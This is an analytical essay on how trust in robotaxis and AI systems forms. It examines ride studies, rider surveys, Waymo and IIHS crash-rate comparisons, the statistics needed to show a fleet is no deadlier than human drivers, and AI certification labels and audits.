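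A rise of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have other causes. The study had no comparison group, and the two experimenters in the car may have reassured nervous passengers. No car failed during the rides, so the result applies only to successful rides. Among the 20 participants with driving licences, the increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), though a real effect could easily fail to reach significance in a group that small.

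The wording of the questionnaire may also account for part of the rise. Four of the six questions asked for a prediction before the trip and a report afterwards. For example, participants first said whether they *would* feel safe in the vehicle, then whether they *had* felt safe. A passenger can feel safe for 40 minutes without changing what she expects of the car on another road. The other two questions, about whether she would avoid such a car in complex traffic or terrible weather, stayed the same and would be a better test of whether trust had spread to conditions she had not seen. Wang and colleagues averaged all six into one score.

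Before-and-after scores also miss how trust changes during a ride. *Users’ Trust Evolvement in Fully Driverless Robotaxis During First Ride* (*Human Factors*, 2026), a fuller on-road study, investigates these changes and how the passenger, the system's design and the traffic affect them. For *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, a think-aloud study with the same set-up in Guangzhou, Wang, Hu and colleagues asked 30 first-time riders to rate their trust every two minutes and explain any change. Trust went up and down in 16 riders, rose in 11, held steady in two and fell in one.

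Passengers mostly attributed increases in trust to cautious, smooth driving, such as keeping a safe distance and giving way to pedestrians, though one remarked that driving conservatively is not the same as driving safely. One trusted the car more after its screen displayed a small motorcycle that had just appeared. Another trusted it less because it did not slow down on a hill, and a third could not make sense of a lane change. Eleven riders described sudden braking, emergency steering or abrupt lane changes, so even a ride without failures could be uncomfortable.

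### Sharing the road with the car

Most people who encounter a robotaxi are outside it. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) had 33 pedestrians spend 20 minutes crossing a road in Guangzhou as many times as they safely could, at a crossing without traffic lights. Robotaxis were operating in the area, and the operator Pony.ai sent one past repeatedly. The experimenters told participants that this car was unmanned, but a safety driver sat in the front seat and never intervened.

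Chang and colleagues report that trust rose significantly, but their statistics are less clear. The effect of timing alone was not significant (p = 0.2). After the crossings, trust depended more strongly on how comfortable people were with such encounters, and this interaction was significant. In a model with such an interaction, the test of timing alone need not describe the average pedestrian, so it does not rule out an average rise in trust. The researchers measured comfort only at the end, so the experience may have affected people's comfort instead of being shaped by it.

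Pedestrians who admitted to more careless habits, such as crossing without checking the traffic, trusted the cars more. Chang and colleagues suggest that the cars responded safely to every mistake, so careless pedestrians saw more evidence that the cars were reliable. If so, the experience could teach people to step out without looking, even though 20 minutes of successful crossings cannot establish that a car will notice them every time.

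Long, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Before and after riding*, found that an unsatisfactory ride could also make attitudes worse. They interviewed 161 people before and after a ride in an automated shuttle on open roads in Dunedin, Florida, and recorded how the shuttle performed, including how often it braked abruptly. Abrupt braking caused the most concern when participants imagined themselves as drivers sharing the road with the shuttle, and less when they thought as pedestrians or passengers. This reaction is sensible, since a driver following the shuttle has to stop in time when it brakes.

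The Dunedin result is more informative about calibration than another rise in trust after a smooth trip would be. Jacovi and colleagues proposed testing whether trust is warranted by changing a system's quality and checking whether trust changes with it. In Dunedin, ride quality happened to vary, and opinions changed with it, at least for braking.

### Riders and everyone else

In February and March 2026, researchers surveyed 8,567 adults across the United States, about 7% of whom had ridden in a self-driving car. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala report that nearly 72% of those riders would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else. They call previous experience the strongest predictor of comfort, ahead of age, income or education.

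People decide for themselves whether to ride, and those who already like the idea are more likely to do it, so the survey doesn't show that a ride would make most sceptics comfortable. This self-selection could explain the whole gap between riders and non-riders. In the whole sample, 24.7% of adults would be comfortable riding alone. If riding changes nobody's mind, and about 20% of those people have taken a ride compared with 2.6% of the rest, then 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders will be comfortable, which is what the survey found.

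Self-selection could explain the entire gap only if comfortable people were about eight times as likely to have ridden. The same data show differences of similar size between other groups. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 or over, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. Riding probably changes some minds, but the survey cannot show how many. Adjusting for age and education would not solve the problem, because people of the same age and education can still differ in how much they like the idea of a driverless car.

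The two groups also answered from different kinds of knowledge. Batur and Pendyala asked people to respond from their expectations or, if they had any, their experiences, so riders could describe a memory while non-riders had to guess.

Three in four Americans also wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and the same share wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. People who had ridden were just as likely to want both as people who had not. This is more striking because enthusiasts, who are more likely to choose to ride, might be expected to care less about such safeguards. These results give little support to developers who hope that free rides will reduce demands for regulation.

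Other comparisons of riders with non-riders have the same weakness. *User Experience and Analysis of an Autonomous Shuttle Service* found that 86% of riders and 66% of non-riders reported trust in a shuttle service at the University of Michigan. In *Seeing is believing*, a survey of Phoenix residents published by the robotaxi company Waymo, only 14% of respondents had been inside a self-driving vehicle, and all described themselves as informed about the technology and favourable towards it. Even before-and-after figures can come from a self-selected group. In a North Carolina shuttle pilot summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), the share strongly agreeing that automated vehicles are safe rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. The pilot carried 1,718 passengers, but the figures come from 204 people who chose to answer an online survey advertised at the stops and on board.

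### A randomised comparison

Random assignment would remove the self-selection problem. A company that gives away first rides could choose recipients by lottery from all applicants, then survey both winners and losers.

The closest study to this design, *UF & UAB's Phase I Demonstration Study* (Classen, Sisiopiku and colleagues, 2021), randomly assigned 104 older drivers to start with either a real automated shuttle or a driving simulator in automated mode, and then had each group try the other. The drivers rated their trust on a 100-point scale at the start and after each ride.

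| Order of rides | Before | After first ride | After second ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, then simulator | 62 | 73 | 74 |
| Simulator, then shuttle | 67 | 75 | 70 |

*Classen and colleagues label the groups inconsistently in two of their tables. These figures follow the one that lists the rides in order.*

Trust rose by 11 points after a first ride in the shuttle and by 8 after one in the simulator. Simulator riders could not learn whether a real vehicle's sensors or brakes work, yet their trust rose by most of the same amount. Much of the rise may therefore come from familiarity with the idea, or from answering the same questions twice. The study cannot separate these explanations because every participant took a ride of some kind.

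Trust fell from 75 to 70 when people moved from the simulator to the real shuttle. The simulated car drove through a busy town centre, while the shuttle circled a deserted bus depot because the team did not yet have federal permission to carry participants on public roads. Trust was higher after the simulated drive, even though only the shuttle ride gave people evidence about a real vehicle.

### What a smooth ride can establish

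A passenger who finishes a ride unharmed has completed one trial without a failure. At 95% confidence, the exact zero-failure bound still allows a fatal crash rate of up to 95% per ride. After 100 safe rides, the limit is 2.95%, or about one ride in 34. No company could operate a car nearly that dangerous for long, so the passenger has learned nothing new about the risk of a fatal crash.

For example, suppose human drivers have one fatal crash in 10 million rides and a dangerous robotaxi has one in 100,000, which would make the robotaxi 100 times as deadly.

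| Rides without a fatal crash | Highest fatal-crash rate per ride left open (95% confidence) | Chance that the dangerous robotaxi would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.999% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99.97% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 99.9% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5% |

A regulator who thought there was a 20% chance that she had the dangerous car would lower that estimate to 19.98% after 100 safe rides. Evidence that the car is as safe as human drivers would require about 30 million safe rides, so developers use the crash records of whole fleets.

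Fatal crashes are very rare, but passengers also care about things that happen on most trips, and they can learn about those by riding. Suppose a badly tuned car brakes hard on half of its rides and a well-tuned car on one ride in 20. A single ride without hard braking has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.95, or 0.53, which nearly halves the odds that the car is badly tuned. Ten such rides in varied conditions cut those odds about 600-fold. A regular passenger can therefore judge whether the car is badly tuned without the developer's statistics.

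*How Autonomous Bus Trials Affect Passengers' Views*, by Fonzone, Fountas and colleagues, reports a survey of 490 passengers on an automated full-sized bus that ran a 22-kilometre route in the east of Scotland at up to 80 km/h. The technology exceeded the expectations of 61.7% of them. The main predictors of that answer included satisfaction with the smoothness of the ride and low expectations, so the figure partly reflects how little some passengers had expected. The paper also reviews earlier trials, including one of a Norwegian shuttle whose users generally felt safe but disliked its low speed and abrupt braking.

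Predictability also affects safety directly. A cyclist who knows how early a robotaxi slows down can plan around it, and she can learn this only by watching robotaxis.

Everyday driving can reveal something about the risk of serious crashes when both have the same causes. A car that often detects pedestrians late will brake sharply many times before it hits someone, which gives its passengers some warning. But a crash caused by an unusual obstacle or a rare software fault may follow thousands of comfortable trips. Hard braking is also ambiguous, since the car may have just prevented a collision. A developer could resolve some of this uncertainty by publishing how well rough rides predict crashes across its fleet. Until then, a comfortable ride is only weak evidence of safety.

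### Whether the trust lasts

Researchers usually measure trust as soon as the ride ends. For *The Interaction Gap*, Hunter, Konishi and colleagues brought 25 people back to a driving simulator after a week. In the first session, participants supervised a partly automated car that sometimes braked abruptly. Trust rose in 17 of them during that session, then fell in 12 of those 17 over the following week. It fell in seven during the session, then rose in six of those seven over the week. The correlation between the change during the session and the change over the week was −0.57, and Hunter and colleagues infer that people forget some of the trust or distrust they have gained.

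Random error in the questionnaire could produce nearly the same result, so the study is weak evidence of forgetting. The score at the end of the first session is used to calculate both changes, as the end point of the first and the starting point of the second. If someone happens to give an unusually high answer then, her trust will seem to rise and later fall. If nobody's real trust changed and each score varied randomly to the same extent, the expected correlation between the two changes would be −0.5, and two-thirds of those who seemed to gain trust would seem to lose some later.

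Longer studies that Hunter and colleagues describe suggest that trust can persist. In one, trust did not change significantly between a simulator drive and the moment before a ride in a real automated car eight weeks later, though the simulated car had worked perfectly. In another, people made ten drives over two months using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Their trust rose until about the fifth drive, then levelled off. Five drives are enough to learn how such a system brakes but far too few to learn how often it fails badly, so trust may settle long before drivers have evidence on serious failures.

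Experience may also change what people pay attention to. In a Swedish shuttle trial reviewed by Fonzone and colleagues, comfort overtook safety and travel time as the strongest influence on continued use once people had more experience. Regular passengers may stop thinking about safety because nothing has happened to remind them of it. Where robotaxis have become ordinary, opinion leans favourable but is far from unanimous. In a poll of 1,077 San Francisco voters, reported in Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings.

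Trust built through use can also survive a fault. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) reports two simulator experiments in which trust grew over the first interactions, dipped after a malfunction and recovered as the drive continued. Trust did not dip in a group for whom the researchers had made the system more transparent. A few more minutes of normal driving are a good reason to trust the car again if the fault would have recurred in that time, but not if it occurs once in a thousand trips.

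## Statistical safety records

A robotaxi company can count crashes over more miles than any passenger will travel, so its record can reveal risks that a passenger would not discover from pleasant rides. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They injure people far less often than human drivers do on similar streets, and independent researchers who checked an earlier part of the record agree. It is still uncertain whether the cars also kill people less often.

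### How to read a crash rate

A crash count means little without the exposure, which is the amount of driving it covers. A growing fleet can have more crashes every year while its cars become safer. Analysts therefore divide crashes by miles driven and compare the result with a benchmark for human drivers.

The human benchmark for a fleet's crash rate has to come from similar driving. Waymo estimates that, in the areas where its cars drive, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet could cut its crash rate by about 70% by moving from San Francisco to Phoenix. To prevent this distortion, Waymo uses police crash records and traffic estimates from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives the most weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

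A comparison of automated and human drivers must also count the same events for both. Waymo has had to report even scratches to the federal government, and in 41% of its reported collisions every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. But people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for these unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower.

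A less obvious error is confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. Suppose two drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, although each driver crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the human benchmark must count crashed vehicles too. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet with the lower number makes it look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

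Analysts also separate crashes by severity, because minor ones are too common to say much about the harm people fear most.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

*Waymo's figures to June 2026, for all its locations combined and regardless of fault.*

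The 95% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo could plausibly have had three such crashes if its long-run average over that distance was anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. If the human figure is exact, the true reduction is therefore probably between 85% and 99%. The reduction would still be large if some crashes had been misclassified. If ten more turned out to have caused serious injuries, it would be 78%.

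The figure for all injuries is based on many more crashes and has barely changed as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that found an 80% reduction over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records for automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They kept 736 of these after excluding cases that happened off public roads, that were not really crashes, or in which a person had been driving, and two that lacked a usable description.

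Researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

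Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate of 82%. But their crash rates, 0.28 per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, were both less than half of Waymo's figures. Waymo counts minor alleged injuries, adds unreported human crashes and gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, while the IIHS team did none of this. The two studies also cover different periods and cities, so the close match is partly luck. Still, two methods with different weaknesses both found a large reduction, which is better evidence than either result alone.

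The IIHS study also shows why intervals matter. Three of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a cyclist, a rate 19% higher than for human drivers. The interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high, so the result provides almost no evidence about cyclist safety. Over its longer record, Waymo reports nine crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65. In the IIHS study, other vehicles also rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often. Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, repeated that figure without its interval, which narrowly includes no difference.

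Teoh and colleagues chose their own method, but they depended on Waymo for the mileage and for crash descriptions, nearly all of which were partly redacted. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so the team could count 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, which has since closed, but could not calculate a crash rate. A company with a poor record can keep its mileage private, so the published records probably make the industry look safer than it is. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, limits his conclusion to "these driverless cars".

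Waymo would find it difficult to hide a crash that badly hurt someone, because the police, a hospital and an insurer would also have records. Insurance claims are a useful check because injured people file them, not the company. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars over 25 million miles than for human drivers. Although Waymo took part in the study, it had less control over the events being counted.

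### How many miles to show that a fleet is no deadlier

Americans suffered 1.02 road deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a release from the federal road safety regulator. If a fleet had driven without a single death, the zero-failure bound gives the distance it would need to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below that:

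3 ÷ (1.02 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 294 million miles

At the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, from NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), the required distance without a death is 273 million miles. Waymo has driven almost exactly that far, but not without a death. Zipper (2026) reports in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that its cars had been in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either.

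The calculation also works when a fleet has had deaths. The 3 in the formula is the average number of deaths at which there is a 5% chance of seeing none. That average rises to 4.7 for a 5% chance of seeing at most one death, and to 6.3 for at most two. A fleet with two deaths therefore needs about 617 million miles to support the same claim.

Waymo has had two deaths in 127 million miles, too few to support a comparison with the average American driver. A fleet exactly as deadly as the current national average would have at least two deaths over that distance 37% of the time. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's rate is worse than the average American driver's, but he also accepts that two deaths are too few. Waymo's rate is one death per 64 million miles, and Zipper puts the American average at one per 80 million.

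The national average is also a poor match. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths, whereas Waymo's two are fatal crashes involving its cars. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. On non-freeway roads in the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, counting each driver separately. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles. At this rate, human drivers would have been in 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, so Waymo's two are slightly fewer than expected rather than more.

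| Human benchmark | Miles needed with no fatal crash | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| National death rate, 1.02 per 100 million miles | 294 million | 465 million | 617 million |
| Drivers in fatal crashes in matched cities, 2.2 per 100 million miles | 136 million | 215 million | 285 million |

*Distances needed to show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is below the benchmark. The first row assumes one death in each fatal crash.*

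By the matched benchmark, Waymo would be close to proving that its fatal crash rate is lower than human drivers' if it has had no more fatal crashes since. But the benchmark uses data from 2021 to 2024, and American roads have become less deadly since then, so Waymo probably needs more miles than the benchmark implies. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate comparison for them.

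Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles, partly because even a good fleet will probably have some deaths along the way. Robotaxis half as deadly as the national average would have only a 22% chance of driving 294 million miles without a death, and every death raises the distance required.

Waymo's record on serious injuries is some evidence about deaths, since the same mistakes often cause both. Speeding and drunk driving kill many people, and Waymo designs its cars to do neither. But a rare fault that usually killed someone would barely affect the count of serious injuries until there had been many deaths.

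### What a good average leaves out

Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software. Koopman told Zipper that a faulty update could turn the car into a "death machine" by next Tuesday, and that companies should "reset the odometer" after each major change. Waymo now drives enough to do this for injury crashes. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, so its cars drove about 50 million in the following three months. At its usual rate, Waymo would have about 34 injury crashes over that distance, so a doubling would be obvious. But human drivers would have only about one fatal crash over the same distance, so a quarterly count could easily miss an update that made fatal crashes several times more common.

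Robotaxis also have fewer occupants to injure because they often drive empty. Koopman estimates that a robotaxi carries one passenger half the time and nobody the other half, an average of 0.5 people, compared with 1.5 in an ordinary taxi, including the driver. He would therefore expect a third as much harm to robotaxi occupants even if the two crashed equally often. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. But empty cars cannot explain the whole record, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. They also cannot explain why crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common.

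Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, objects that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving freeways out of the human benchmark makes the comparison fairer, but the result can't show how the cars would do on a freeway. None of Waymo's cities has much snow either. Missy Cummings of George Mason University points out that remote staff sometimes help the cars, and nobody outside the companies knows how much. The safety record therefore reflects both the cars and the remote staff, and it might not hold if a company gave each staff member more cars to look after.

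A lower crash rate per mile would not guarantee fewer crashes overall, because robotaxis may lead people to travel more by car. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit. That understates its case where robotaxis replace human driving, because at 18% of the human rate, it would take more than five robotaxi miles to cause as many injury crashes as one human mile. But when a robotaxi replaces a train journey, all of its crashes add to the total.

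A low average crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Regulators investigate such faults regardless of a fleet's overall crash rate (see the section on what convinces regulators).

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating this average does not make a car "safe". To know whether a robotaxi would be safer for her, a sober, careful driver needs a comparison with drivers like herself. That comparison is hard to make because nobody records how many miles careful people drive.

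### How safe people say a car must be

Most people think of themselves as careful drivers. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a representative sample of Americans how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Among the 1,745 people who answered both questions, the median estimate was that 66% of accidents would disappear. Only 11% of respondents would ride in a car that was 10% safer than the average driver. People who thought they were safer drivers tended to want a safer car.

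The 66% figure could be accurate for most drivers, even though it looks absurd. If nine out of ten drivers each had one accident in a decade and the tenth had 21, the total would be 30. It would fall to 10 if everyone drove like one of the nine, so each of those nine could truthfully say that two-thirds of accidents would disappear. People also had no way to rate themselves below average on this scale.

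The second study fixed both problems by asking 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, however accidents are distributed. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76%, so many respondents must have been wrong. In each study, Shariff and colleagues asked some participants about a human taxi driver instead of a self-driving car. In the second study, people demanded more of the car than of the taxi driver at all but the lowest levels of safety.

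This version was also flawed because the question explained "safer" in terms of the lifetime chance of dying in a crash, but asked for the answer as a rank among drivers. Someone who chose 75 may have meant a car safer than 75% of drivers, or one that prevents 75% of deaths. Published crash records don't show where Waymo ranks among drivers, so there is no simple way to tell whether it meets the standard these people set.

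Overconfidence in their own driving does not seem to be the main reason people hold self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers. In the third study, with 1,925 online participants, Shariff and colleagues told half of them that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. These participants rated their own safety about 12 percentile points lower than the others did and demanded less of human taxi drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not differ detectably. On average across both groups, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

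Another possible reason is that people mind some deaths more than others. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. The second vaccine would fail people about half as often, but any harm it caused would feel like a betrayal. Robotaxis may face the same reaction. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of their accidents and disengagements happen in situations that people find routine. Passengers may resent a crash they would have avoided themselves, even if the car prevents more crashes than it causes.

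Participants in all three studies answered questions about hypothetical cars whose safety level was stated as fact, so they did not have to decide whether to believe a company's figures.

### Whether the figures persuade

British surveys suggest that smaller safety improvements can gain public support. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports results from DeepSafe, a British automated vehicle project for which the consultancy DG Cities surveyed 1,000 people in December 2024. The survey used a "competent and careful" driver as its comparison, which is the legal standard Britain has adopted for such vehicles.

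| Safety of the vehicle, compared with a competent and careful driver | Would use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | about 75% |

In one DeepSafe survey, more than a third of respondents would accept a car that was only as safe as a careful driver, while just 11% of Shariff and colleagues' respondents would accept one slightly safer than the average driver. The surveys' different countries, years and wording may all contribute to the gap. For example, people may worry that "average" drivers include drunk and distracted ones, whom "careful" excludes. In a second DeepSafe survey, in February 2025, nearly twice as many people supported the widespread introduction of automated vehicles when the promised reduction in deaths and serious injuries was 10% as when no change was promised.

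People may undervalue such a promise because they underestimate how many people are hurt on the roads. In 2023, 29,711 people were killed or seriously injured on British roads by the official count, but the average guess was 11,402. A 10% cut would spare about 2,970 people, but someone who believed the average guess would expect it to spare about 1,140. Suraci proposes campaigns to correct this misconception. She also cites an estimate that human error causes 88% of accidents, which would be riskier to use in a campaign than the casualty count. Shariff and colleagues explain why a similar American figure, 94%, overstates what automation could prevent. Investigators tend to blame human error when they find no obvious mechanical failure, a machine might have crashed in the same situation, and automated cars also make new mistakes.

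In an online experiment, 938 Americans read a message that portrayed either self-driving technology or its manufacturer as high or low in competence and high or low in integrity. People who read high-integrity messages had a stronger intention to use the cars than those who read low-integrity ones (4.76 versus 4.34 on average) and gave more support to policies that favour the cars, whether the message was about the technology or the company. High competence helped only when the message was about the technology. The effects were small, with integrity explaining less than 2% of the variation in people's intentions. Because every message was either favourable or unfavourable, the experiment can't show whether praise raised trust or criticism lowered it.

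Publishing a crash record can be some evidence of a company's integrity if the record could have embarrassed the company. Waymo lets anyone download its crash list and mileage, so outsiders can look for errors. A company that released only its best percentage would also be claiming competence, but outsiders couldn't check the claim.

Good safety records have not yet made most Americans comfortable with self-driving cars. Shariff and colleagues cite polls by the American Automobile Association in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020. By early 2026 they had driven around 200 million miles in several cities, yet in Batur and Pendyala's national survey just under a quarter of adults said they would be comfortable riding alone in one. The polls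 and the survey asked questions too different to measure a trend. But if people meant the thresholds they gave in surveys, a car with 82% fewer injury crashes should appeal to more than a quarter of them.

Many people may never have seen the figures, and others may not believe them. Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of state road safety officials, responded to the IIHS study by urging people to judge the cars on data from millions of miles rather than on "a single viral video". Such a video reaches people who will never look up a crash rate. To test whether people are unaware of the record or don't believe it, researchers could show it to a random half of a sample, attribute it to either Waymo or the IIHS, and compare how much trust changed.

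### Forecasts that nature marks every day

Meteorologists at the National Hurricane Center, which issues the official US forecasts, now use AI models alongside the physics-based models they have relied on for decades. The AI models build a record much faster than robotaxis do. While a storm is active, the center issues a full forecast every six hours, with positions up to five days ahead, and forecasters can measure the errors within days. A single season can produce hundreds of comparisons between an AI model and other models.

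Suppose an AI weather model forecasts more accurately than its rival in 60 of 100 independent comparisons. That result is about 7.5 times as likely if the AI model wins 60% of the time in the long run than if the two are equally good. Real forecasts are not fully independent, because a model that misjudges a storm at noon will probably still misjudge it at six, but a few seasons provide plenty of separate storms. A robotaxi fleet would have to drive about 200 million miles without a death to provide equally strong evidence that it practically never kills anyone, rather than killing as often as American drivers do.

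Comparing storm forecasts is also fairer than any comparison between robotaxis and human drivers. Every model forecasts the same storm, so nobody has to adjust for anything like easier streets or unreported crashes. The developer commits to a forecast before the outcome is known, and the center can score it independently. Forecasters can also try an AI model with little risk, because they can read its prediction next to the others and ignore it when it looks wrong, while a robotaxi passenger can't reject a bad turn before the car makes it.

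A good average score is weaker evidence of how well a model forecasts the rarest storms. A model can have an excellent score on ordinary hurricanes but have been tested on very few that strengthened violently just before landfall, where a bad forecast leads to the most deaths.

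## Third-party certification and audits

A certificate lets people rely on someone else's check instead of reading crash statistics themselves. In most experiments, people trust an AI system more when it carries a label. But those experiments rarely let people check whether the label was deserved, and real certifiers have approved untrustworthy websites and a dangerous airliner. How much a certificate should affect trust depends on who issued it and how.

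### Four questions about the checker

Certificates, audits, ratings and seals differ in who checks the system, against what standard, who pays, and what the checker may publish or stop.

| | Who checks | Against what | Who usually pays | What the checker can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | A body other than the developer | A stated standard, which the system passes or fails | The applicant | Withhold the certificate, which blocks sales if the law requires one |
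| Audit | Outsiders, contractors or the developer's own staff | Rules, specifications or the developer's claims | The organisation under audit | Report to whoever commissioned it, often in private |
| Rating | Usually an outside body | A scale with several grades | Varies (insurers fund the IIHS's crash-test ratings) | Publish bad grades as well as good ones |
| Seal | The issuer, if anyone | Often unclear to people who see it | The organisation that displays it | Withdraw permission to display it |

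A seal can represent a thorough audit or no audit at all. *AI Certification*, a review of existing schemes, advises designers to make sure that companies put into practice what the seal stands for.

Payment matters partly because whoever pays usually chooses the auditor. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in 60% of unsafe systems and wrongly reports one in 5% of safe systems. A clean report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or 0.42, and should lower a reader's estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe from 20% to 9.5%. Now suppose the developer privately hires four such auditors and publishes only one clean report, if it gets any. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, an unsafe system will get at least one clean report 87% of the time, and a safe system practically always will. The published report should then lower the estimate only to about 18%, but a reader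 who doesn't know about the other three auditors will still lower it to 9.5%.

### Labels on imaginary AI systems

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested a real label, the Swiss Digital Trust Label. To earn it, a company must pass an audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The researchers interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 Swiss residents. Each respondent chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. After learning about the label, respondents rated the same systems again as if those systems had earned it.

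Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. These are small to medium effects by the usual conventions. The survey had no comparison group, and before giving their second rating, respondents said whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. About 71% said yes, and some of them may have raised their ratings to be consistent with that answer.

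De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning whether people saw a label. In their first two studies, participants imagined applying to a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. The simple label stated that the system was trustworthy, and the detailed one also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The third study added a university admissions system and two that recommended music and television series.

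| Study | Participants | Label | Rise in trust in competence | Rise in intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, recruited through social media and direct messages | Simple | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 232, recruited the same way | Simple | 2.06 | 2.21 |
| 2 | As above | Detailed | 2.63 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 846, chosen to resemble the UK population | Detailed | 0.79 | 0.64 |

*Differences from people who saw no label, on scales from 1 to 7.*

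Labels raised trust in every study, but the size of the effect is unreliable. The simple label had about twice the effect in the second study as in the first, although both studies used the same imagined system and recruitment method. The detailed label had by far its smallest effect in the third study, which had the largest and most representative sample. That study also found no sign that the label mattered more when the stakes were high, whereas Scharowski and colleagues had found that it did.

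The labels also raised trust in the system's goodwill and integrity, which the researchers measured with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being." In the first study, it rose by 0.84 points, almost as much as trust in competence. The simple label gave no information about whether MyJob cared about anyone, so a general good impression may have influenced people's other answers.

In the third study, participants who saw the label also read that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria proposed by the European Commission's advisers. Anyone who believed this had reason to trust the system more, but no participant could watch the system work, see the panel's report or compare a strict certifier with a lax one. The experiments therefore show that labels persuade people, but not whether labels help them judge systems accurately. To test that, researchers would have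 to label both good and bad systems and check whether people could tell which labels to believe.

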